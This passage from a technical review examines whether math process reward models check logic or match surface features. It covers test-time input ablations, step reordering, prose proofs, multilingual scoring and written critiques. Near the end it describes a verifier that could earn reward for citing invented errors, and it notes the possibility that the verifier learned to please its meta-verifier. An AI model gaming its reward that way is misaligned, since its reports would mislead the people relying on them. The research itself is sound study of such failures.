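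The shares are rough because a different training run could easily move the single-equation model's gain on MATH with the Qwen2 base up or down by one point, which would change its share from 49% to 74% or 23%. The direction of the gap is more certain, because the gap was between 2.0 and 3.7 points in all four comparisons.

Ma and colleagues attribute this difference to logical coherence. They reason that if context improves the scores, the PRM must be able to determine whether a step follows from the earlier ones. The greedy search gives this interpretation some support. The five candidates at each step share the same history, so detecting that the history is bad doesn't help the PRM choose among them. Earlier equations can help it choose only through their relation to the new one.

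That relation need not be logical, though. Earlier equations also show which numbers the solver has computed, whether the new equation repeats an old one, and how far the solution has progressed. Two features of the design could also produce a gap without any checking.

If the Math-Only model receives the problem statement, the gap between it and the single-equation model measures the combined value of the problem statement and the earlier equations, because the single-equation model gets neither.

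The other is the training data. The value of a state depends on its whole history, and the description of the training pairs does not limit them to states with the same history. After the false subtraction 60 − 42 = 24, the step 24 ÷ 6 = 4 is part of a low-value state. The single-equation model would have to learn that this correct division is bad, even though its input leaves out the earlier error. Pairs whose ranking depends on such an error are noise for this model, and they would lower its accuracy even if the Math-Only model used the earlier steps only to detect miscalculations.

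### Matching numbers or checking steps

The simplest alternative to logical checking is number matching, where the model scores a step highly if it uses numbers that have already appeared. Suppose the solver has written 5 × 12 = 60 and 60 − 42 = 18, and there are three candidates for the next step.

| Candidate | True arithmetic | Starts from familiar numbers | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 ÷ 6 = 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
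| 60 ÷ 6 = 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 9 ÷ 3 = 3 | Yes | No | Yes, after halving both numbers |

A PRM that matches numbers can't distinguish the first two candidates, and it scores 60 ÷ 6 = 10 above 9 ÷ 3 = 3. A PRM that checks the reasoning scores 9 ÷ 3 = 3 higher. Whether a step uses the latest result is a slightly better cue, and it distinguishes the first two candidates. But it fails on the baker's other plan, 60 ÷ 6 = 10, 42 ÷ 6 = 7 and 10 − 7 = 3, where the second equation is right although it doesn't use the result of the first.

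Algebra is a cleaner test than word problems of whether a model uses the earlier steps. The line 2x = 4 follows from 2x + 6 = 10 even though the 4 is new, while x + 6 = 10 doesn't follow even though its numbers all appear in the original equation. Without that equation, neither line is better than the other. In a word problem, a step like 60 − 42 = 18 is true whatever came before it, so the context mostly determines whether it uses the right quantities.

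If the Math-Only model's advantage came from real inference, one might expect the single-equation model to keep less of the gain on MATH, where many solutions transform one line of algebra into the next. It kept less with the Qwen2 base but more with the DeepSeek base. Ma and colleagues report only final accuracy for this comparison, so their experiment shows that context helps but not how the PRM uses it.

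### Altering the input of a finished reward model

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), Yuhui Xu, Hanze Dong and colleagues at Salesforce instead changed the inputs to four existing reward models at test time. Two were PRMs from the Skywork-o1 series, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The other two, a PRM and an outcome reward model, were versions of Llama-3.1-8B from the RLHFlow project. The Skywork models scored solutions by Qwen2.5-Math solvers, and the RLHFlow models scored solutions by a much weaker solver, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH), OlympiadBench, Minerva Math and an English translation of a Chinese university entrance exam.

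Xu and colleagues made six alterations. Four were truncations that deleted the question, the first half of the steps, the last half of the steps, or every step except the boxed final answer. The fifth, question shuffling, paired a solution with the question from another problem, so the baker's three steps might appear under a question about trains. The sixth replaced the numbers in the question with random ones but left the solution unchanged, so the baker might make 8 trays while the solution still began with 5 × 12.

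They first measured how much each alteration changed the smaller Skywork PRM's score, computing $|r - r^*|$ for 32 solutions to each problem, where $r$ is the original score and $r^*$ is the new one. Removing the question generally changed the score least. Removing the last half of the steps tended to change it more than removing the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed it most. Shuffling questions had a moderate effect and changing numbers had a larger one, both most visibly on GSM8K.

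The order of the 32 solutions may matter more than their exact scores, so Xu and colleagues also computed Spearman's rank correlation between the original and new scores, which is 1 when the two orders are identical. Removing the question changed the order least at every number of candidates from 4 to 32. They concluded that reward models "prioritize structural consistency over causal correctness". They use "causal correctness" to mean that the reasoning answers the question asked, and "consistency" to mean that the parts of the input fit together. The paper appeared at NeurIPS 2025 with the same claim.

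Deleting the last half of a solution doesn't change a PRM's scores for the remaining steps, because a step's score never depends on later steps. Xu and colleagues used the last available step's score as the solution score, so the truncated solution gets the score that the PRM had already given to the middle step of the full solution. We would want a PRM's scores to differ between the middle and the end, since the solver can still go wrong or recover in the second half. The difference is therefore not evidence for the paper's suggestion that PRMs rely on "learned reasoning patterns".

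Deleting every step and keeping only the boxed answer removes too much. A PRM trained on worked solutions has probably never scored a bare answer, so the large change in its score may reflect the unfamiliar format rather than the missing steps. An unchanged score would have been a worse result, because it would mean that the PRM scores only the answer.

### What the alterations cost in accuracy

Best-of-N selection was the more practical test. The table shows average accuracy on four test sets (MATH500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math), with 16 candidates per problem for the Skywork PRMs and 8 for the Llama models.

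| Input | Skywork PRM 1.5B | Skywork PRM 7B | Llama PRM | Llama outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 66.5 | 67.4 | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| No question | 66.1 | 67.2 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| No first half | 65.5 | 66.4 | 30.8 | 32.2 |
| No last half | 64.6 | 65.5 | 29.7 | 32.6 |
| Shuffled questions | 65.4 | 64.5 | 23.2 | 24.0 |
| No reward model | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

(The paper prints 64.5 and 64.7 for the larger Skywork PRM without the last half and with shuffled questions. The accuracies on the four test sets average 65.5 and 64.5, which the table uses.)

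The scores in the smaller Skywork PRM's column range from 64.4 to 66.5, so every conclusion from them depends on differences of at most about two points. The solver got 95.7% of GSM8K right without help, which left a reward model little to improve. The 0.4 points that the PRM lost without the question came from four problems in Minerva Math, which has only 272, since the differences on the other three test sets nearly cancel. Without the question, this PRM did slightly better on MATH500, at 86.0% against 85.4%, which is surely chance.

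The Llama models improved their solver far more, so their results are clearer. The Llama PRM raised accuracy by 8.2 points with the full input and 6.3 points without the question, a loss of almost a quarter of its gain. The outcome model lost 29% of its gain. For both models, removing the question reduced the gain about as much as removing the first half of the solution, and for the outcome model it reduced the gain slightly more than removing the last half. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's heading that the question matters little.

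Shuffling the questions eliminated the Llama models' gains and took accuracy slightly below that of the solver alone. The drop below the baseline may come from how the solutions were sampled rather than from the PRM preferring wrong ones. Xu and colleagues sampled the candidates at a temperature of 0.8, and if they generated the baseline solutions with less randomness, even an arbitrary choice among the candidates would score lower than the baseline. But the PRM did use the question, since a PRM that ignored it would have done as well with a shuffled question as with the right one.

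The row for the missing last half shows how well the PRM can judge a solution halfway through, since it amounts to choosing solutions by the score of their middle step. The paper does not discuss this. With the smaller Skywork PRM, the result is 64.6%, barely above the 64.4% without a reward model. The Llama PRM achieves 60% of the gain it gets with complete solutions, perhaps because the 1-billion-parameter solver makes more of its mistakes early on.

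### Why a missing question may not matter

A solution usually repeats most of its problem. "The baker makes 5 × 12 = 60 rolls and sells 42, so 18 remain, which fill 18 ÷ 6 = 3 bags" leaves little doubt about the question. Let $Q$ be the question, $S$ the solution and $Y$ whether the solution is right. The information that the question adds to the solution is

$$I(Y; Q \mid S) = H(Q \mid S) - H(Q \mid S, Y) \le H(Q \mid S).$$

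The right side is the uncertainty about the question that remains once the solution is known. If the question can be inferred from the solution, this uncertainty is close to zero, and even a perfect grader would lose almost nothing without the question. The small losses of the Skywork PRMs therefore don't show that these models ignore the question.

The bound also shows that a grader needs the question to catch misreadings. Suppose the solver misreads 42 as 24 and writes 60 − 24 = 36 and 36 ÷ 6 = 6. The solution is coherent but wrong, and a grader without the question would infer that the baker sold 24 rolls. A stronger solver misreads fewer problems, which may be why removing the question harmed the reward models for the Qwen solver less than those for the Llama solver. The two comparisons also used different reward models, so this remains a guess.

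Indirect evidence suggests that responses contain usable information about their prompts. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, trained a simple linear decoder to predict the internal representation of a prompt from that of the response. They then tested it on human-preferred responses and on versions of them that another model had reworded in a different style. The original response yielded the better prediction in up to 87.7% of cases, averaged over helpfulness, mathematics and safety. But the decoder did no better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. A wrong solution can reveal its question as clearly as a right one, so a PRM could recover the question without checking whether the solution is correct.

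An experiment on multiple-choice tests could be adapted to show whether PRMs recover a missing question. Language models can answer some of these tests from the options alone, and *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) examines whether they do so by guessing the question. A model writes a question that would fit the options, then answers it. As a control, the model is given the same options with a random question from the test set. To adapt this to PRMs, one could have a model write a question for each solution and compare the PRM's scores when it is given the invented question, the true question or no question.

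Part of the paper's criticism still holds despite this reply. Xu and colleagues found that reward models keep giving high scores to well-structured solutions when the question is removed. A human examiner who received a solution without its question would hesitate to give full marks, because any number in it might be a misreading. A PRM cannot abstain, but it could move its scores towards the middle, and it would have to if those scores reflected how likely the solution is to be right.

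### Consistency and correctness predict the same results

The tests with changed numbers and shuffled questions have a different problem, which is that the consistent solutions are also the correct ones. If the question now has the baker making 8 trays and the solution still multiplies 5 by 12, the solution is wrong, and a perfect grader would lower its score from nearly 1 to nearly 0, the largest change possible. Xu and colleagues treat the large changes as evidence that PRMs respond to consistency, and they are, but a PRM that verified every solution would have produced them too.

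Separating the two requires changing the question but keeping its numbers. For example, the baker could make 5 trays of 12 rolls, pack 42 of them in bags of 6 and sell the rest. The old solution, with its 60 − 42 = 18 and 18 ÷ 6 = 3, still uses every number in the question, but the correct answer is now seven bags. A PRM that matches the numbers in the question with those in the solution would still score it highly, while one whose score depends on what the numbers stand for would score it lower.

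*Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a related contrast to build training data. It starts from a verified chain of inferences, copies it up to some step $k$, and inserts a step that does not follow from the initial facts and the earlier steps. It then recomputes everything after step $k$ as if the inserted step were true. The misreading of 42 as 24 is an error of this kind. The later steps are coherent with the error, so a PRM that rewards coherence alone would not penalize them and can detect the error only at the step that introduces it.

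Researchers on natural language inference have had a similar dispute over whether models ignore part of their input. The task is to decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, and classifiers trained on the hypotheses alone do better than chance. Their success does not show that models trained on both sentences also ignore the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took cases that the partial-input classifiers got right and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input were able to change their predictions to match.

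A follow-up, *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023), covered more tasks and datasets and found that full-input models do rely on such shortcuts in some of them. Similarly, a PRM may use the question even when it doesn't need it to score the steps.

The finding that a wrong question does more harm than a missing one has a parallel in a PRM built to check premises. *Grounding the Score* (2026) describes this PRM, which is designed for problems with images and compares the visual claims behind each step with a structured list of facts from the image. Deleting the list lowered its benchmark score by 5.35 points, while shuffling the facts so that they no longer matched their objects lowered it by 7.64. Misleading evidence is worse than none for anything that uses evidence, so this pattern alone doesn't show that a PRM is flawed.

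Some later measurements on PRMs do not reproduce the pattern either. In *Reward Under Attack*, the larger Skywork PRM's scores fell by the same average amount for missing and shuffled questions, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores changed much more for shuffled ones. How much a PRM depends on the question seems to vary from model to model.

### Steps in a different order

If PRMs responded to logical consistency, a harmless change in the order of the steps should not affect their scores. In the baker's other plan, the solver can work out 42 ÷ 6 = 7 before or after 60 ÷ 6 = 10, because neither result depends on the other. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) reordered only steps that were independent in this way. They took 5,000 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had the same model insert an error midway through half of them, and kept 4,687 after discarding unusable cases. For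 each PRM, they computed the correlation between solution scores and correctness before and after the reordering.

| Model | Correlation before | Drop after reordering | Solutions whose score rose by over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM | 0.381 | 0.152 | 32.8% |
| Skywork-o1 PRM | 0.412 | 0.115 | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math PRM | 0.395 | 0.049 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.035 | 21.5% |

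The Math-Shepherd PRM lost 40% of its correlation and the Skywork PRM 28%. The scores of these two depend at least partly on whether the steps come in a familiar order, which is not a logical property, so "consistency" is too generous a word for that dependence. The other two were much less sensitive, as was an ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct instructed to judge the steps, whose correlation fell by only 0.014 from 0.340.

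Some of the lower scores that PRMs gave to reordered solutions may have been correct. Three annotators examined a sample of 500 altered solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones were no longer valid. Shihab and colleagues removed the invalid cases that the annotators found, but the annotators had not examined most of the solutions, so a similar proportion of the remaining reordered solutions was probably invalid.

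Shihab and colleagues explain the drop as noise. If reordering adds a random amount to each score, unrelated to correctness, then the correlation $\rho$ shrinks to

$$\rho' = \rho \, \frac{\sigma_S}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_\eta^2}},$$

where $\sigma_S$ is the spread of the original scores and $\sigma_\eta$ that of the noise. For the Math-Shepherd PRM, the fall from 0.381 to 0.229 would require noise 1.3 times as large as the original spread. Their own plot of its scores points to a different explanation. The flawed solutions moved up while the correct ones stayed roughly where they were, which noise unrelated to correctness would not do. It looks more as if the new order made some errors harder for the PRM to detect, and that is the more worrying result for anyone who wants it to catch them.

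### Contradictions, missing premises and inherited errors

*PRMBench* (2025), which has 6,216 solutions with 83,456 step labels, tests separately for several failures of coherence, including contradictions between steps, circular arguments and steps that lack a condition they need. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 67.4 on contradictions, 55.0 on circular arguments and 57.7 on missing conditions, compared with 65.5 overall. Further training on 12,000 pairs of examples brought the score for missing conditions to at most 60.4.

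A contradiction appears in a solution as two conflicting statements, but a missing premise leaves no such conflict in the text. A circular argument is similar, since all its statements can agree with each other. The PRM's weaker result on missing premises is consistent with the high scores that reward models gave to solutions shown without the question.

Two recent papers trace the weakness to training. *ContextPRM* (2025) claims that conventional PRMs judge the correctness of each step in isolation, and trains its own model on the coherence between consecutive steps. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) makes a narrower and more accurate claim, that the usual training objective classifies each step without modeling how one partial solution depends on the previous one. The input includes the earlier steps, but if the newest equation is enough to predict the label,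 training does not require the model to learn that dependence.

More context does seem to help a PRM. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) scores each solution twice, once in the normal order and once with the steps reversed, so that the second pass judges each step with the later steps as context. The normal pass was better at judging late steps and the reversed pass at judging early ones, so in both cases the better pass had more of the solution as context.

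An error in an earlier step also makes later steps harder to label. In the flawed baker solution, 24 ÷ 6 = 4 is correct arithmetic, but the 24 comes from the false equation 60 − 42 = 24. Jia and colleagues consider the correctness of such a step ill-defined on its own, so they label the whole solution up to that point, and every step after the first error counts as wrong. To match these labels, a PRM has to take the earlier error into account. If it scored each equation by itself, it would get the later steps wrong.

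*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) judges whether a step is valid separately from whether its premises are correct. A language model first identifies which earlier steps each step depends on, then checks the step against only those. The step 24 ÷ 6 = 4 depends only on the subtraction, and it is correct given that subtraction. The method then follows the links between steps and marks the division as valid but based on a faulty premise, a distinction that a single number between 0 and 1 cannot express.

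## Scoring plans and explanations written in words

The instruction "Take away the rolls she sells" is good advice if following it leads to the right answer, though it is neither true nor false. A PRM that scores it before anyone does the subtraction therefore has to predict whether following it will lead to the right answer. The Next-Thought model from *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* has this task. In the greedy search, it chooses among the guide's five thoughts based on the solution so far, without the student's replies to them.

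The table compares its gains with those of two other PRMs from the same paper, in percentage points over the solver alone.

| PRM base | Test set | Full-Context | Newest equation only | Next-Thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K | 7.73 | 3.64 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | 7.42 | 6.30 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2-7B | GSM8K | 4.47 | 3.18 | 3.26 |
| Qwen2-7B | MATH | 4.42 | 1.92 | 0.24 |

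In three of the four comparisons, the Next-Thought model added almost nothing. PRM accuracy at ranking preference pairs during training was also poor for both base models on both datasets. Ma and colleagues conclude that language models have difficulty capturing and evaluating the logic implicit in natural language.

The Qwen2 result on GSM8K doesn't fit that conclusion well. The Next-Thought model kept 73% of the Full-Context gain there and scored 0.08 points higher than the single-equation model, a difference of one problem. The way the training pairs were labeled also suggests a different explanation for the three poor results.

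### Why a good plan can get a bad label

Reinforcement learning has separate names for the value of a situation and the value of a choice. $V(s)$ is the chance that the solver reaches the correct answer from state $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is that chance when the solver is in state $s$ and has adopted plan $a$ but has not yet carried it out. The plan can lead to several new states $s'$, depending on what the student writes, so its value is an average over them:

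$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s').$$

Suppose the student carries out "Take away the rolls she sells" correctly nine times in ten, and writes 60 − 42 = 24 the tenth time. If the correct state has a value of 0.95 and the incorrect one 0.05, the plan's value is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

The Next-Thought model should learn this average, but its training data contain only single outcomes. In the tree search, the student carried out each proposed thought once, at a temperature of 0.7, so it could make random mistakes. Since all four PRMs were trained on the same preference pairs, each thought was given the value of whatever the student wrote after it.

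Two of the guide's six proposals might be "Take away the rolls she sells" and "Subtract the rolls she sells". The student answers the first with 60 − 42 = 18 and the second with 60 − 42 = 24. The resulting states have values of 0.95 and 0.05, a gap above the 0.7 threshold, so they form a training pair. The Full-Context model can learn from this pair that 24 is wrong. The Next-Thought model receives only two phrases that mean the same thing, one labeled "better" and the other "worse", so it can learn only an arbitrary preference for "take away" over "subtract".

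Such pairs limit how accurate the model can become. Suppose five of the six plans are workable and the student has a 10% chance of slipping on each. The workable plans form ten pairs, and each pair has an 18% chance of combining a success with a slip, so 1.8 pairs are misleading on average. The bad plan forms pairs with the workable plans that succeeded, which adds 4.5 pairs on average. Misleading pairs therefore make up 1.8 of 6.3, or 29%. A perfect judge of plans would have to guess on those, so it would rank only 86% of all pairs correctly. If all six plans were workable, every pair would be misleading and the judge could do no better than 50%.

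The final search puts the Next-Thought model at a second disadvantage, because it must choose a plan before the calculation exists, even though the student now replies at temperature zero and each plan leads to one fixed calculation. If all five plans are workable and each calculation has an independent 10% chance of a slip, a perfect judge of plans picks a correct step 90% of the time. A PRM that receives the calculations and recognizes slips fails only when all five are wrong, which happens one time in 100,000. Real slips are less independent, because similar plans tend to produce similar errors. Still, a smaller gain for the Next-Thought model would be unsurprising even if it judged language flawlessly.

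These handicaps cannot explain everything in the table. Both base models were trained on the same preferences and had the same limit, yet on GSM8K the Next-Thought gain was 3.26 points with Qwen2 and 0.91 with DeepSeek-Math. With full input, the order was reversed. Qwen2 is the general-purpose model, so it may be better at interpreting instructions in words, which would support a version of the paper's conclusion. However, a single training run per model is weak evidence for that.

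Comparing GSM8K with MATH gives only weak evidence about whether calculation slips are the Next-Thought model's main problem. In *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*, Gao, Cai and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to classify the errors of a 7-billion-parameter solver. Logical and calculation errors were about equally common on GSM8K, while logical errors were far more common on MATH. If calculation slips were the main problem, we would expect the Next-Thought model to do relatively better on MATH, but it did worse. However, a plan for a MATH problem can be as short as "Factor the polynomial", which leaves most of the reasoning to the student, so logical errors can also arise after the plan, where the Next-Thought model cannot detect them.

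### How to separate the two explanations

In a better experiment, the student would carry out each plan many times, perhaps sixteen, and continue every result to a final answer. The experimenter would label each plan with its average outcome and train the Next-Thought model on pairs whose averages differ clearly. If the model learned well, noisy labels were the problem. If it still failed, the paper's explanation would become more likely.

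If a process reward model scores plans written in words poorly, the words may not be the cause, because these plans also lack the result that a completed step has. A plan written as an unevaluated expression, such as "60 − 42", also lacks a result but is in notation. Training one model on plans in words and another on the same plans as unevaluated expressions, with identical labels, would show whether words are the obstacle. If both models did equally badly, the missing result would be the cause.

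Another check needs little compute and no training. The student could carry out both plans in each existing pair again, and the experimenter could count how often the gap between them disappears or reverses. Frequent reversals would mean that the original labels carried little information about the plans. Ma and colleagues report none of these tests, so their result leaves open whether PRMs can evaluate logic in words.

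### Words that narrate and words that carry an inference

The guide's thoughts also show only one use of words in mathematics. "Take away the rolls she sells" restates the equation beside it, and a reader who skips it loses little. In other arguments, the inference is made in words and the equations only support it. Each of the four arguments below contains a mistake, although every equation and inequality in them is correct under its stated assumptions.

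| Use of words | Argument | Mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Narration | "Add the rolls she sells: 60 − 42 = 18." | The words misdescribe the calculation, but the result stands. |
| Case split | To prove that n² + n is always even: "Let n = 2k. Then n² + n = 2(2k² + k)." | The case of odd n is missing. |
| Without loss of generality | To prove that a² ≥ ab for all positive a and b: "Without loss of generality, a ≥ b. Multiply by a." | Swapping a and b changes the claim, which is false for a = 1 and b = 2. |
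| Choice of theorem | For f(x) = 1/(2x − 1): "f(0) = −1 and f(1) = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem f is zero somewhere between." | The theorem requires a continuous function, and f has a break at x = 1/2. |

"Without loss of generality" means that the remaining cases follow by symmetry from the one under discussion. This is a substantial claim, and it is the only false one in the third argument. If a PRM received only the inequalities, a ≥ b and then a² ≥ ab, nothing in its input would justify a lower score.

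The guide's thoughts were usually just narration, so the finding that PRMs work about as well without them applies mainly to narration.

### Solutions in other languages

Translating a solution changes all of its narration but leaves the equations almost unchanged, so a PRM that depended on familiar English phrases should do noticeably worse in other languages. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Multilingual Chain-of-Thought in Process Reward Modeling*, trained PRMs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on PRM800K and Math-Shepherd data, in English and machine-translated into German, Spanish, French, Russian, Swahili and Chinese. The PRMs then selected among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem by mean step score, in the seven training languages and in Japanese, Bengali, Telugu and Thai.

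| Solver | Test languages | PRM trained on the test language | PRM trained on English | PRM trained on all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Seven training languages | 42.5 | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | Four others | – | 32.9 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-math | Seven training languages | 43.3 | 43.6 | 44.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-math | Four others | – | 36.3 | 36.4 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | Seven training languages | 55.1 | 54.9 | 55.6 |
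| DeepSeekMath-7B-Instruct | Four others | – | 41.9 | 43.7 |

(For the first solver in the four other languages, the paper prints 39.1 and 39.4. The accuracies it lists for those languages average 32.9 and 33.3, which the table uses.)

The English-only PRM stays within 1.8 points of the multilingual one in every comparison. For two of the three solvers, it does slightly better than PRMs trained on the test language. Evidently, what a PRM learns from English step labels doesn't depend on English wording.

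One possible explanation for this result is that the PRM scores mainly the equations, as in the experiments that removed the thoughts. Another is that the base model represents "take away" and its German or Chinese equivalent in similar ways, so the PRM can use the words in any language it can process. Wang, Wu and colleagues list no accuracy without a PRM alongside these results, so it is unclear how much of its benefit the PRM keeps in each language. Accuracy in Swahili was only 25% to 31%, but that may reflect the models that wrote the solutions more than the PRMs that scored them.

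The same experiment might not test translation with newer solvers. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) finds that frontier models almost always reason in English, even when the question is in another language, and that their errors on translated competition problems are mostly faulty logic or arithmetic rather than misunderstandings of the question. *mR3* (2025) trains general-purpose reward models on data in 72 languages. These scorers write out their own reasoning, and the paper reports that English remains the most effective language for their prompts and reasoning.

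### Checking proofs in prose

Proofs test whether a scorer can follow an inference in words, because they often use case splits, symmetry claims and appeals to theorems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to 80 recent problems from competitions such as the International Mathematical Olympiad. Of these solutions, 78.5% answer open-ended questions, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours labeling the 1,860 steps. They marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or used a result without sufficient justification.

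The table shows balanced F1, which combines accuracy on correct and incorrect cases in the same way ProcessBench does. Random guessing would score 50 on individual steps.

| Scorer | Output | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Written critique | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | Written critique | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Written critique | 53.5 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Written critique | 18.4 | 2.5 |
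| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Score | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Score | 42.4 | 32.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, where the task is also to find the first error, and 37.3 here. The strict rule about relying on earlier mistakes can't explain this drop, because it only affects steps after the first error. The drop doesn't measure the effect of prose alone, because the problems are also harder and the solvers stronger than in ProcessBench, and stronger solvers make subtler mistakes.

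Weak scorers consistently failed by accepting nearly every step. Pandit and colleagues examined two steps that Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, wrongly accepted. In one, the solver showed that an equality holds at a single point, then treated it as an identity between polynomials. In the other, the solver split a problem into cases and left out a branch. Two examples are too few to show how common such errors are, but neither was a calculation error. The case split on even and odd n above fails in the same way.

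Some of the weakness comes from the scorers' training data. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model for equally long on two datasets. Its balanced accuracy on whole Hard2Verify solutions was 72.8% after training on proofs with Lean-derived labels and 63.1% after training on PRM800K. On another set of olympiad proofs, the PRM800K-trained version accepted about 79% of the proofs, while human graders passed only 30%. A model can therefore learn to check prose better than it does from PRM800K, although the two datasets differ in subject matter as well as in labels. *ProofVerifier* (2026) also reports improvements at every model size from training on written proofs. Its 32-billion-parameter version judges 82.4% of held-out proofs correctly.

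### Do stronger models still miss errors in words?

GPT-5's score of 85.8 shows that prose does not generally prevent models from checking steps. On whole solutions from the same benchmark, GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of 89.7%, while four commercial models from 2026, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 81% and 86% in tests by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues. The two papers used different prompts, so the newer models are not necessarily worse, but there is no sign of a large improvement.

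More advanced mathematics creates many more opportunities for error. For *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), mathematicians with doctoral-level training analyzed 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral exam problems. A model then judged each proof and explained its verdict. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared the explanation with the experts' analysis, and its assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

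| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected with a sound explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

These rates are worse than one should expect on typical proofs, because Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which repeated checks by a smaller model had disagreed, which favors plausible mistakes. Even so, every model in the table accepted more than a quarter of the flawed proofs.

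GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed proofs. In 74 of them, the main error was a reasoning error, a category that covers unjustified leaps, circular arguments, false claims and miscalculations. In another 25, the argument was incomplete or referred wrongly to an earlier step. Kong and colleagues infer that verifiers struggle most when they have to examine an argument as a whole. That is plausible, but they do not report how many errors of each type GPT-5.5 caught, so reasoning errors may make up most of the missed cases because they are the most common type.

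GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, such as when it treated a conventional omission or an equivalent formulation as a serious error. Prose proofs always leave something out, so a scorer needs a standard for what a competent reader can fill in. Equations like 60 − 42 = 18 rarely require such a standard. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats a model's tendency to accept or reject steps as a property in its own right, so a model can follow the mathematics and still be too strict or too lenient.

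A rigorous style may also make false statements harder to detect. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that a single overall check found the errors in 8 of 10 invalid research-level proofs. The two it missed presented false claims in a rigorous-looking form, and the claims came from areas the model knew poorly. The sample is very small, but it suggests that a scorer relies on form when it cannot judge the content.

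### Writing a critique before scoring

The best scorers in these tests all write an analysis before their verdict. Pandit and colleagues' comparison of critics with PRMs can't isolate the effect of writing, since the models differ in size and training. Their test of reasoning effort isolates it better because the weights stay the same. When gpt-oss-120B could write more before labeling the steps of a proof, its balanced F1 rose from 61.5 to 74.6. For the 20-billion-parameter version, a majority vote over up to 16 short analyses brought no meaningful improvement. A longer analysis apparently finds errors that repeated short ones miss.

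Early attempts helped much less. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained a model on 30,000 written critiques before training it to output ordinary step scores. When this PRM chose among 256 solutions, accuracy was 87.6% on GSM8K and 37.8% on MATH500, compared with 87.1% and 36.7% without the critiques. The gains amount to about seven problems on GSM8K and six on MATH500.

The quality of the critiques may have limited the method. GPT-4 judged only 59.7% of steps on MATH correctly without labels, so Gao and colleagues gave it each step's label and asked it to explain it. Part of the data came from Math-Shepherd, whose rollout labels can mark a correct step as wrong. In those cases GPT-4 would have had to explain an error that did not exist, although graduate students reviewed the data afterwards.

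A verifier can also learn to invent errors through its reward. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to describe the problems in a proof and then give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The original reward depended only on the output format and the distance between the predicted score $s'$ and the expert's score $s$:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot (1 - |s' - s|).$$

The verifier received the full reward even if it gave a proof 0 for an imaginary miscalculation and the expert gave it 0 for a missing case. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the problems the verifier reports exist and justify its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the verifier receives no reward if it invents a problem and is rated 0.

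The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. Accurate scores therefore don't guarantee that a verifier has found the real errors. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the meta-verifier that rated the analyses also supplied the reward, and the verifier may have learned to get high ratings from it.

The last two columns of the AdvancedMathBench table show the same gap in other companies' models. About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections lacked a sound explanation. For Claude Opus 4.8 the share was 8%, but it rejected far fewer flawed proofs.

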